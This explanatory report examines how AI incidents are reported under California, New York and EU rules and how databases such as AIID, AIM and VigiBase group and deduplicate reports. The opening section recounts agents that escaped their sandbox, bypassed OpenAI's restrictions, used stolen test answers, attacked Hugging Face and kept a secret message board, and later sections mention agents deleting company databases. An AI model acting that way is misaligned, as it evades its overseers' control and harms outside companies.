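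The most widely covered AI incident of 2026 may not have been reportable. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines the attack under the incident definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Only California's reporting duty could have applied in July, because New York's and Illinois's had not yet begun.

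Nobody is known to have died or suffered physical injury, and the financial damage was limited. That rules out every category except deception, which has three elements:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. However, Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that public accounts in July did not reveal whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
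2. **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, because OpenAI did not design the test to elicit an attack on a real company.
3. **The behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this attack was far from killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion in property.

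KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says more firmly that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's wording exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, so deception that occurs during a test of hacking skill is not automatically exempt.

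The case for reporting is also stronger than the one Arnold and Llerena could make in July. Investigators later found the agents' secret message board, which makes deception easier to argue. The law's definition of catastrophic risk refers to cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and to models that evade their developer's control. The attack involved both, although at a much smaller scale than the definition requires. A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to file, though another could reasonably have disagreed.

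It is also unclear whether the EU rules required a report. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and explicitly mentions cyberattacks. If OpenAI was following the Code, the five days would have ended no later than 26 July, since it publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July. But the Code also adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and Latham & Watkins' list of the outcomes covered by that definition does not include a cybersecurity breach. To meet the definition, the attack would need to have caused one of the listed outcomes, such as serious harm to property.

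There is little evidence of what OpenAI filed. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This doesn't establish that it used California's reporting portal. No one has publicly confirmed a filing with Cal OES, but filings are confidential, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't file.

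California's lawsuit doesn't settle the question either. The state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) adds that the 31-page complaint alleges misleading statements to consumers and the public. Neither account mentions a failure to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI may have filed a report, the attorney general may have doubted that the law required one, or he may have preferred broader claims.

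The attack could therefore appear twelve times in AIM and not at all in California's annual total. An analyst who used the official total to correct the news data could wrongly conclude that the attack never happened. Most of the other incidents among the 80 the attorney general cites may also fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

### What anonymised annual totals can show

Researchers will have to work with totals rather than individual reports. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and New York's exemption still applies when the state passes a report to another government body. The EU treats filings as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

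Cal OES must produce anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 1 January 2028. The Code's reporting commitment does not include a public total for the EU, but suppose the AI Office also published one, and that in one year California reported six incidents, New York five and the EU four.

The number of distinct incidents, *N*, is the sum of the totals, minus the incidents shared by each pair of authorities, plus those shared by all three:

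*N* = 6 + 5 + 4 − (shared by California and New York + shared by California and the EU + shared by New York and the EU) + shared by all three

If no two authorities received the same incident, *N* is 15. If California received every incident that the other two did, and New York received every incident that the EU did, then *N* = 15 − (5 + 4 + 4) + 4 = 6. The totals alone allow any *N* from 6 to 15.

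The legal texts can narrow this range. New York uses California's definition and thresholds but covers fewer models, so every incident a developer must report to New York should also go to California. If so, New York's five incidents are all among California's six, and only the EU's four can add to the count. The total is then between 6 and 10.

A breakdown by type of harm would help even more. Suppose only one of California's six incidents involved an injury, while all four of the EU's did. The two lists could then share at most one incident, so there would be 9 or 10 distinct incidents. Neither state's law requires such a breakdown, but "aggregated information" is broad enough to allow it.

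These calculations assume that the lists of California and New York really do nest. There are several reasons why they may not:

- California's law may turn out not to reach some developers outside the state.
- New York requires a report once a developer reasonably believes that an incident occurred. Some of these beliefs will prove wrong, and California may never receive a report.
- The states count incidents by when they review them. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2027, its New York report is due by 23 December and its California report by 4 January. The incident could therefore appear in New York's January 2028 total and California's January 2029 total.

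A researcher can partly test the assumption by comparing the two states' totals for the same year. If New York's total is larger, its list cannot be a subset of California's. The first comparison will be possible with the January 2028 reports, because California's first report covers a period before New York's reporting duty begins.

Even the range from 6 to 15 is correct only if each authority counts each incident once. The true number could be below 6 if Cal OES counted amended reports as new incidents, or above 15 if the AI Office counted a report covering several similar incidents as one.

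### Sharing and equivalence clauses

Officials, unlike outside researchers, could compare the actual filings. The laws give them some power to do so, but how much varies.

New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", for reasons that include coordinating with other agencies. In California, Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". If that last phrase means only California's own agencies, Cal OES could receive New York's reports and find duplicates between the two states, but New York's office could not do the same because California could not send it reports. A federal agency could receive reports from both states.

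California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sending a report, whereas New York's office can choose whether to consider them. To match reports, the states could avoid much of this risk by sharing only the developer's name, the dates and a reference number.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU only if they have confidentiality agreements with them, according to Arnold and Llerena. They favour such agreements between the EU and the United States because the AI Office may receive information useful to American public safety and cybersecurity. The same agreements could allow officials to identify incidents reported in both the EU and the United States. It is less clear that the Commission could make an agreement with California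 or New York alone, so the federal government might have to act as intermediary.

The equivalence clauses would lead to fewer separate filings. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as their own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then meets the state's reporting duty by following it. Illinois goes further and requires its emergency management agency to designate equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

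New York, unlike California, requires developers that use this route to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. If Northmere used this route, New York would still have a copy, which officials could easily match to the federal report. California might have no record, so its annual total could fall even if the number of incidents did not.

These clauses cover only federal standards, so a New York filing cannot replace a California one, and an EU filing cannot replace either. Federal policy may end the state filing requirements, however. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

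New York's office could make it much easier to match reports of the same incident without new legislation. It can add reporting requirements, including on information after an incident, so it could require developers to list the other authorities they have notified and the reference numbers they received. Drug regulators already use shared case numbers this way. California's law gives Cal OES no comparably broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but developers can still include the numbers voluntarily. New York's 72-hour deadline will often come first, so a developer could include its New York reference number in its statement to California and its EU report.

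## How AI incident databases group reports

AIID and AIM both rely mainly on news coverage, so both need a way to group articles about the same incident. Human editors do this for AIID. AIM uses software that stops adding articles to a story after about four days, which helps explain its many duplicates.

### How AIID's editors place a new report

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, treat a report as evidence and an incident number as the editors' own account of an event. When someone submits a report, an editor follows these steps:

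1. Search the existing incidents by summary, company, system, place and any distinctive phrase.
2. If the event already has a number, attach the report to it.
3. If it is a different event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm, consider recording it as a variant of the existing incident.
4. If the event differs more than that, give it a new number and link it to related incidents where useful.
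5. If the report describes no specific event, file it as an issue or leave it out.

An editor who can't tell whether the event is new should keep the report and ask for a review.

Reports of later developments stay with the original incident, even if they add victims, correct figures or announce a lawsuit. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes under the same incident number as the first local news story. AIM has no such rule, and has a separate entry for OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack.

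AIID defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice, but usually doesn't if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

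An issue is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed this category because reports that described a risk but no event were accumulating in AIID's review queue. At least nine of them concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian.

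Once such a case emerged, every further misidentification by the same system would be a variant. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because editors could not research and write up every repeated failure of a widely used system, such as the thousands that a popular chatbot could produce.

The variant rule also affects what counts as one incident. Northmere's two database deletions probably fit the definition of variants, because the same agent did similar damage at two companies, so an analyst who counted only AIID's incident numbers would count them once. But editors may give an event its own number if treating it as a variant would hide different actors, places or consequences, so another editor could reasonably count the deletions as two incidents. If the system behind either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link the two as related incidents instead.

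### Cases that editors find hard

Some harms have no clear start or end. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm, and the harm continued long after the accusations, with some children going into foster care. AIID records the whole scandal under one incident number, although each family's case could be a separate incident.

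In other cases, the sources group events that editors would prefer to separate. AIID assigns incident numbers to individual Tesla crashes, but it also assigns one to a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Reports of such investigations often lack the details needed to tell the crashes apart. If one of those crashes also has its own number, it is in the database twice.

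Disinformation campaigns cause the same problem. AIID has an incident number for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and others for wider Russian campaigns. Atherton and McGregor explicitly allow separate numbers for a campaign and a single event within it, if each is useful and well documented. This helps readers find the event, but anyone counting has to remove the event records to count campaigns, or the campaign records to count single events.

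The rules for harm to society as a whole may also have changed. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID accepted such cases as incidents, including a finding that YouTube recommended more election fraud content to users who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, editors should file statistical disparities as issues if the source identifies no specific events. Editors might therefore file the YouTube finding as an issue today, and a fall in incidents of this kind could reflect the new guide.

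### How AIM turns articles into entries

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a commercial service that collects articles and clusters them into events. The best public descriptions of the clustering are about ten years old, so details may have changed. Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues (2015), in *News Across Languages*, describe a system that converts each article into a list of numbers, one for each word. The number is high if the word is frequent in the article but rare in other recent news:

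Weight of a word = times it appears in the article × log(number of articles / number of articles containing the word)

The software then compares the article with the average, or centre, of each existing cluster. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common:

Similarity = (**a** · **c**) / (|**a**| × |**c**|)

Here **a** is the article, **c** is the centre of the cluster, and the vertical bars denote length. The article joins the closest cluster if the similarity is above 0.4, and otherwise starts a new one.

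Suppose only three words matter in the coverage of the Northmere outage: "clinic", "outage" and "Northmere". Early articles don't name the company, so the centre of their cluster has the weights (4, 3, 0). Another early article has the weights (3, 4, 0). Its similarity to the centre is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it joins the cluster. Three days later, a newspaper article with the weights (1, 4, 8) reveals that Northmere's agents were responsible. Its similarity is only 16 / (5 × 9) = 0.36, so the software starts a second cluster for the same outage.

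Names make the software more likely to split coverage of one incident into separate clusters. *Event Registry* (Leban, Fortuna and colleagues, 2014) describes the original version of the system, which gave the names of people, companies and places much higher weights than ordinary words. This helps to separate similar outages at different companies, but it also makes the first article to name a developer less similar to earlier coverage. The software partly compensates by regularly checking whether to merge or split clusters.

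The software compares new articles only with active clusters. In the 2015 version, it removed a cluster from the comparison once the cluster's oldest article was more than four days old. This kept the system fast and prevented new articles from joining old stories, but an article published a week after the first one had to start a new cluster, however similar its wording.

A cluster becomes an event with its own number only when it contains enough articles, so a story that a single local newspaper covers may never reach AIM. The software clusters each language separately and uses a trained classifier to link clusters across languages. If the classifier misses a link, the French and English coverage of one incident becomes two events.

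AIM's own software takes over from there. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it has worked as follows since November 2024:

1. It retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
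3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, AIM records a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles by different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

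The OECD explains in *Event Registry data* that, before November 2024, AIM used a model to estimate the probability that a sentence described an AI incident involving two things named in it, such as a company and its product. The model recognised incidents with a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%, but these figures don't measure how well AIM grouped them. The OECD describes no equivalent of step 5 in the old method and publishes no error rate for that step in the new one.

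Step 5 is AIM's main protection against duplicates. AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Comparing summaries has no stated time limit, so it could in principle catch these articles. But AIM writes each summary when it creates the entry and apparently doesn't update it, so the model would have to match an April article about Northmere's agents with a March summary of a cyberattack from an unknown source. For common types of incident, such as deepfake fraud, the ten closest summaries could all describe other cases.

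AIM can also make the opposite error by combining separate incidents. Paeth and colleagues note that journalists sometimes merge incidents into a larger story and leave out the details that editors need to separate them. Software that groups articles cannot divide an article, so an article about several incidents can become a single entry. This probably happened when AIM combined attacks by OpenAI's, Meta's and Anthropic's models.

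### Ranking existing incidents for a new report

Since 2022, AIID's editors have had a tool that suggests the most similar existing incidents when someone enters a report. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, who built the tool, tested it by removing reports from the database and checking whether it could match them to the right incident (*Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, 2022). It did so about 94% of the time. It did worse on short texts, and incidents with few reports seemed less likely to get high scores.

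In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested newer methods on the same task. They used AIID's data from 28 October 2024, which contained 815 incidents and 3,805 reports after they removed the issues. They trained their models on 75% of the reports, tuned them on 12.5% and tested them on the remaining 475.

For each test report, a model ranked all the incidents by how similar their titles and descriptions were to the report's title and text. In one incident, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to AIID's description, 24 workers went to hospital, but according to one report's headline, 54 needed treatment. A good model has to match that report to the incident despite the different numbers.

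Russo and colleagues compared four ways to match reports to incidents. BM25 scores two texts by the words they share. A second version of BM25 adds search queries generated by the language model T5. Cross-encoders process the report and the incident together, while sentence transformers convert each into a list of numbers and compare the lists.

| Model | Correct incident in top 3 | Correct incident in top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank (top 10) |
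|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% | 0.541 |
| BM25 with T5 | 70.4% | 79.0% | 0.653 |
| Cross-encoder (quora-roberta-base) | 51.3% | 74.1% | 0.440 |
| Cross-encoder (ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2) | 66.6% | 83.7% | 0.584 |
| Sentence transformer (multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1) | 97.4% | 98.8% | 0.950 |
| Sentence transformer (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 98.0% | 98.9% | 0.957 |
| Sentence transformer (multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1) | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.965 |

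The mean reciprocal rank is higher when a model puts the correct incident near the top of its list. A report scores 1 if the correct incident comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is not in the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain lowers the score more gently for lower places. The last model in the table also did best on this measure, with 0.971 for the top ten.

The three sentence transformers were far better than the other models, but the differences among them are too small to matter. The best model's scores for the top three suggestions imply that it put the correct incident first for about 94% to 95% of reports. If AIID had automatically accepted the first suggestion for each report, roughly 25 of the 475 reports would have gone to the wrong incident. An editor who looked at three suggestions would have seen the correct one for all but about nine reports.

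With titles alone, the best model placed the correct incident in its top three for only 77.2% of reports. With descriptions, the figure was 98.9% for those shorter than the median and 97.3% for the rest, so length made little difference.

The benefit of more training data is less clear than Russo and colleagues suggest. They trained the model on five increasingly large sets, from 571 to 2,855 reports. Its top-three accuracy rose from 92.1% with the smallest set to 95.3% with the largest, but fell to 88.3% with the third. Its top-ten accuracy was the same with the largest set as with the smallest. The largest set was about the size of the full training set, and Russo and colleagues don't explain why the model did worse with it than the 98.2% in the main test.

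These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on new reports. AIID's editors write an incident's description from its reports, so some descriptions may already contain facts from the test report. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all of an incident's reports together when splitting the data. The model may therefore have trained on other articles about the incidents it was tested on.

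A bigger problem is that every test report had a correct incident to find, which many reports don't have in practice. Each of the 815 incidents must have had a first report, so about one report in five had no existing incident to match when it arrived. A ranking model would still have ranked some incident first for each of these reports. If AIID automatically accepted the top-ranked incident, it would wrongly merge every new incident into an existing one. To avoid this, the software would need to treat a report as new when its best match scores below a set minimum, and Russo and colleagues did not test such a minimum.

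They did not test short confidential filings either. The statements that California and New York require are brief and need not resemble news articles. The test of titles alone is the closest comparison, but even that may overstate how well the model would match these filings. Journalists write headlines to tell readers what happened and to whom, while a company's lawyers may prefer to leave out the victim and the product. Officials who want to use such a model should first test it on filings whose matches they already know.

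### Comparing the two approaches

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Editors read and place each report | Software does the routine work |
| Speed | No fixed deadline | Usually one to four days after the event |
| Consistency | Editors can depart from the rules | Same steps each time, but results depend on the coverage |
| Typical grouping error | Several events under one number | One event in several entries |

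AIM can cover far more news than AIID. In 2026 the OECD listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards, while AIID's numbering had reached about 1,800 by November, six years after its launch. Some of the difference is due to AIM's hazards and duplicates, so AIM does not necessarily contain ten times as many incidents. The OECD puts AIM's daily output at about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another. At 30 a day, editors would have to check almost 11,000 new entries a year.

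AIID's grouping is more reliable for counting incidents because an editor can recognise that a lawsuit or a newly named developer relates to an incident already recorded. Its errors are also easier to correct, since the guide encourages editors to note unusual decisions. AIM is more useful for noticing new incidents quickly. A database could combine the two approaches, with software suggesting matches and editors deciding only the uncertain ones.

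### What happens when the databases are joined

Records in AIID and AIM often don't correspond one to one. Suppose AIM has six entries for Northmere and AIID has two incident numbers. Number 1 covers the clinic outage, and number 2 covers the deletion of the retailer's database, with the insurer's deletion as a variant.

| AIM entry | Matching AIID number |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack takes clinics offline | 1 |
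| Northmere's agents blamed for clinic outage | 1 |
| AI agent deletes retailer's database | 2 |
| AI agent deletes insurer's database | 2 (variant) |
| Northmere under pressure after outage and deletions | 1 and 2 |
| Voice clone defrauds a bank | None |

The outage, the two deletions and the bank fraud are four incidents, but several common ways of joining the databases give a different number.

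| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Add the AIID numbers and the AIM entries | 8 |
| List every match, plus unmatched entries, and count the rows | 7 |
| Count AIID numbers, plus unmatched AIM entries | 3 |
| Put all records connected by a match in one group | 2 |

Number 1 matches two AIM entries about the outage alone, and these are duplicates. Number 2 also matches two entries about a single event each, but these describe different incidents. Because the number of matches is the same, an analyst has to check AIID's variants to distinguish duplicates from separate incidents. The analyst gets the correct total of four by counting the variant separately and not using the article about Northmere's troubles to link the two numbers.

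The databases also define their categories differently. AIID counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard, because its definition of an incident requires actual harm. If an analyst keeps only AIM's incidents before joining the databases, the scam that the bank employee stopped will appear to be missing from AIM. Matching the records before filtering them is safer.

Dates are another obstacle. AIID's editors prefer the date the harmful event happened and use a report's publication date only as a last resort. According to Leban and colleagues, Event Registry uses the date that a cluster's articles mention most often, or the articles' average date if no date is common enough. A cluster of April articles about Northmere could therefore have an April date, while AIID's record would be dated 3 March.

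Shared identifiers would make the databases much easier to join. McGregor and colleagues proposed a format with a database's name, an incident number and a variant number, so that "AIID:2.1" could identify the insurer's deletion. The name would distinguish incidents that have the same number in different databases. Someone would still have to establish that an AIM entry and an AIID number refer to the same event, and record the link in at least one of the databases.

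An analyst also needs to keep such links up to date. When AIID's editors merge two incident numbers, they redirect the old number to the one they keep, but a copy of the database downloaded before the merge still contains both. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of their copy and to check important findings against the live site.

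## How VigiBase scores a pair of reports

When two records share no case number, an analyst has to decide from their contents whether they describe the same incident. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden does this for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's drug safety database. The centre has used a program called vigiMatch since 2014 to find duplicates, according to its *vigiMethods* page.

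vigiMatch gives each pair of reports a match score. Details that agree raise the score and details that differ lower it. The reports are anonymous, so the program relies on details that many patients share, such as age, sex, dates, drugs and reactions. Officials matching California's filings with New York's would be in a similar position, with little more than a developer's name, a date, a legal category and a short statement to compare.

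### How each field adds evidence

vigiMatch builds on a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics published in 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, sort pairs into links, non-links and possible links. The sorting depends on two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that two records agree on the field if they are duplicates.
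- *u* is the probability that they agree if they are not duplicates.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Its example for *m* is date of birth, which agrees in only about 98% of true matches because people occasionally make typing errors. Its example for *u* is sex, which is the same for two unrelated people about half the time.

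If two records agree on a field, the odds that they are duplicates change by a factor of *m*/*u*. If they disagree, the factor is (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*), which is normally below 1. Each factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the records are duplicates, divided by its probability if they are not. When the fields are independent of one another, an analyst can multiply their ratios together. Programs usually add logarithms instead:

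Points for agreement = log₂(*m* / *u*)

Points for disagreement = log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

Each point added to the score doubles the odds of a match, and each point subtracted halves them. A field missing from either record adds nothing, as Fellegi notes in his *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*.

The score doesn't give the probability of a match by itself. That also depends on how common matches are among all the pairs:

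Odds of a match = starting odds × 2^score

Probability of a match = odds / (1 + odds)

### Matching two invented state lists

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in one year California receives 40 reports of critical safety incidents and New York receives 30, and that 20 incidents are reported to both. There are 40 × 30 = 1,200 possible pairs, of which 20 are true matches.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Ratio if they agree | Points | Ratio if they disagree | Points |
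|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.98 | 0.30 | 3.27 | +1.71 | 0.03 | −5.13 |
| Date within a week | 0.80 | 0.04 | 20 | +4.32 | 0.21 | −2.26 |
| Internal use | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | +0.58 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| Incident type | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | +1.00 | 0.46 | −1.12 |

If a pair agrees on all four fields, its likelihood ratio is 3.27 × 20 × 1.5 × 2, or about 196. The starting odds of a match are 20 to 1,180, or 1 to 59. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 196/59, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of about 77%.

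Counting pairs gives the same answer. About 49% of the 20 true matches should agree on everything (0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70), which is about 10 pairs. About 0.25% of the other 1,180 pairs should do so by chance (0.30 × 0.04 × 0.60 × 0.35), which is about three pairs. So about 10 of the 13 fully agreeing pairs are true matches. An official who linked only those 13 pairs would make about three wrong merges and miss about half of the true matches.

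| Fields that disagree | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 77% |
| Incident type | 45 | 43% |
| Internal use | 33 | 36% |
| Date | 2.0 | 3% |
| Developer | 1.7 | 3% |

Agreement on the developer is weak evidence of a match when there are few developers. Suppose four companies submit 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the reports. The probability that two unrelated reports name the same company is then 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30, which is the *u* in the example. If an official knew only that two reports named the same developer, the probability of a match would be about 5%.

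The developer field is much more useful for ruling matches out than for confirming them, since a disagreement lowers the score by more than five points. Fellegi makes the same point about a person's sex. Agreement on it is weak evidence of a match, but people rarely record it wrongly, so a disagreement is strong evidence against one. He therefore advises analysts not to use only fields with many possible values.

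But a blank field must not count as a disagreement. The engineer at Northmere's supplier might report the clinic outage to California without naming any developer. If her report agrees with Northmere's New York filing on the other three fields, the likelihood ratio is 60 and the probability of a match is about 50%. A program that treated the blank as a disagreement would calculate a probability of 3%.

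The date is the most informative field in the example, so an unclear definition of it can hide a true match. If California recorded the date of the outage, 3 March, and New York recorded the date of Northmere's filing, 20 April, the probability of a match would fall from 77% to 3%. An official could not easily find such matches by checking every pair in which only the dates disagree, because only two or three of the about 74 pairs would be true matches.

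If many reports confused the two dates, *m* would fall for the whole field. With an *m* of 0.40 instead of 0.80, only about five true matches would agree on everything. The probability that such a pair was a match would also drop to 62%, because agreement on the date would be less typical of duplicates.

An official also has to estimate *m* and *u*. They could estimate *u* from pairs of reports within California's own list. Forty reports make 780 pairs, almost none of which should be duplicates if the office links amended reports to the originals. Estimating *m* is harder because it requires pairs already known to be duplicates. Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, notes that analysts often guess error rates from past experience, but a new state office would have little experience to draw on.

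### Why agreement on a rare value counts for more

The basic method gives the same number of points for any agreement on a field, whatever the shared value. vigiMatch gives more points when the shared value is rare. It uses a "hit-miss model" that Norén (2005) adapted to VigiBase in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*.

The model treats each report as an imperfect record of a true event. For any field, the report may contain the true value (a hit), an unrelated value (a miss) or nothing (a blank). A miss is a random draw from all the values in the database, so it sometimes matches the true value by chance.

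Let *p* be the share of reports with a particular value, and *c* the probability that at least one of two duplicates contains a miss. Leaving blanks aside, two unrelated reports both have the value with probability *p*². Two duplicates both have it with probability *p* × (1 − *c*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the second expression by the first gives:

Points for agreement = log₂((1 − *c*(1 − *p*)) / *p*)

Points for disagreement = log₂ *c*

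When errors are uncommon, agreement on a value with frequency *p* adds roughly log₂(1/*p*) to the score, so a value half as common adds about one more point. The penalty for disagreement is the same for every value of a field and depends on how often duplicates disagree.

Norén fitted the model to VigiBase when it held about 3 million reports and obtained these points:

| Field | Agreement on a common value | Agreement on a rare value | Disagreement |
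|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.68 (female) | 1.22 (male) | −3.22 |
| Country | 1.03 (United States) | 18.45 (Iceland) | −3.80 |
| Outcome | 0.97 (recovered) | 8.19 (died, unrelated to the reaction) | −2.05 |
| Each drug | 4.77 (aspirin) | 21.23 (the rarest drugs) | −2.30 |
| Each reaction | 2.77 (rash) | 20.14 (the rarest reactions) | −0.68 |

A mismatched reaction lowers a pair's score much less than a mismatched drug because choosing the term for a reaction takes clinical judgement, and two doctors may describe the same symptoms differently. Reporters would probably differ in the same way when filling in the "incident type" field in AI reports.

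In one batch of Norwegian reports, the highest-scoring pair, with 77 points, described women aged 50 and 51 whose reactions began ten days apart. The reports had no reaction term in common, but they shared six drugs that doctors do not often prescribe together. Norway's drug safety centre confirmed that two physicians at one hospital had reported the same incident.

Applied to the four AI developers, the hit-miss model gives these results for a pair that agrees on every field.

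| Developer's share of reports | Points for agreeing on the developer | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.30 | 71% |
| 30% | 1.71 | 77% |
| 20% | 2.29 | 83% |
| 10% | 3.28 | 91% |

The 91% could easily be too high, because the model compares only two possibilities, that the reports describe the same incident or that they describe unrelated ones. It doesn't allow for separate but related incidents. Northmere's agent deleted two customer databases in March, and a small company with one faulty agent could account for several similar reports in a month. In such cases, a shared rare name is weak evidence that the reports describe the same incident.

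VigiBase's analysts ran into this problem with countries. Agreement on a small country earned so many points that pairs from that country needed less other evidence to reach the threshold. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) point out that a country with few reports does not necessarily have more duplicates. They removed the country field from the latest version of vigiMatch. In the Norwegian batch, Norén found three wrongly flagged pairs that all came from one dentist, who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in several patients, with the same date for each. Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, likewise found that most of vigiMatch's false positives were related reports.

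Frequencies also depend on where the reports come from. Suppose a drug appears in one of every 10,000 reports worldwide but in one of every five from a country that is running a mass treatment programme. A match on the drug adds about 13 points at the global rate but only about two at the national rate. The 2017 version of vigiMatch used global rates and flagged far too many pairs from some countries. The 2025 version uses national rates when both reports come from the same country. An analyst matching AI incidents should use frequencies from the databases being compared, since reports of loss of control may be rare in the news but common among California's filings.

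Rare values help only if the records contain them. Winkler tested frequency-based points on two files of 20,000 people each from Los Angeles. The number of pairs accepted as matches rose from 12,455 to 13,136, mainly because of rare names. He also tested two files from St Louis. The smaller one had 2,777 records, of which 2,153 lacked a telephone number. Matching worked badly on these files with or without the extra points.

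### Comparing dates that nearly agree

The AI example counts dates as agreeing only if they are at most seven days apart. vigiMatch avoids this sharp cutoff. For ages and dates, Norén added a second kind of error to the hit-miss model, in which the recorded value is close to the true one. He estimated that about 5% of onset dates contain such an error, typically of up to 50 days, and allowed another 1% to be wrong by any amount. Two reports whose dates differ by a few days therefore still gain points, though fewer than for an exact match.

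Partial dates also add to the score. If one report gives only a year and the other gives a full date in that year, the pair gains about 4.5 points. If the first report also gives the month and it matches, the pair gains about eight points instead.

The 2025 version compares all the dates in two reports, including those it finds in the written narrative. For each report, it marks the dates mentioned on a list of days and spreads each mark over a seven-day window. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. It ignores dates that are uncertain by more than a week. It also ignores 1 January, because some organisations used to enter it when they knew only the year.

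This approach would suit AI incident reports, which may contain dates for the incident, its discovery and the filing. Suppose Northmere's EU report contains the dates 3, 6 and 10 March, and its New York report contains 3, 6 and 9 March and 20 April. Two dates match exactly, so the similarity before the spreading step is 2 / √(3 × 4) = 0.58, even though the filing dates are 41 days apart. An official would not need to know which date each office had entered in its main date field.

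Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of multiple dates penalises a mismatch no more than a missing date, so they kept the older comparison of onset dates alongside it.

| Information compared | 2017 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and onset date | Yes | Yes |
| Other dates, including those in the narrative | No | Yes |
| Drugs and reactions | Yes, with global frequencies | Yes, with national frequencies |
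| Country | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Yes | No |
| Patient's initials | Yes | No longer available |
| Reference to another report's number | No | Yes |

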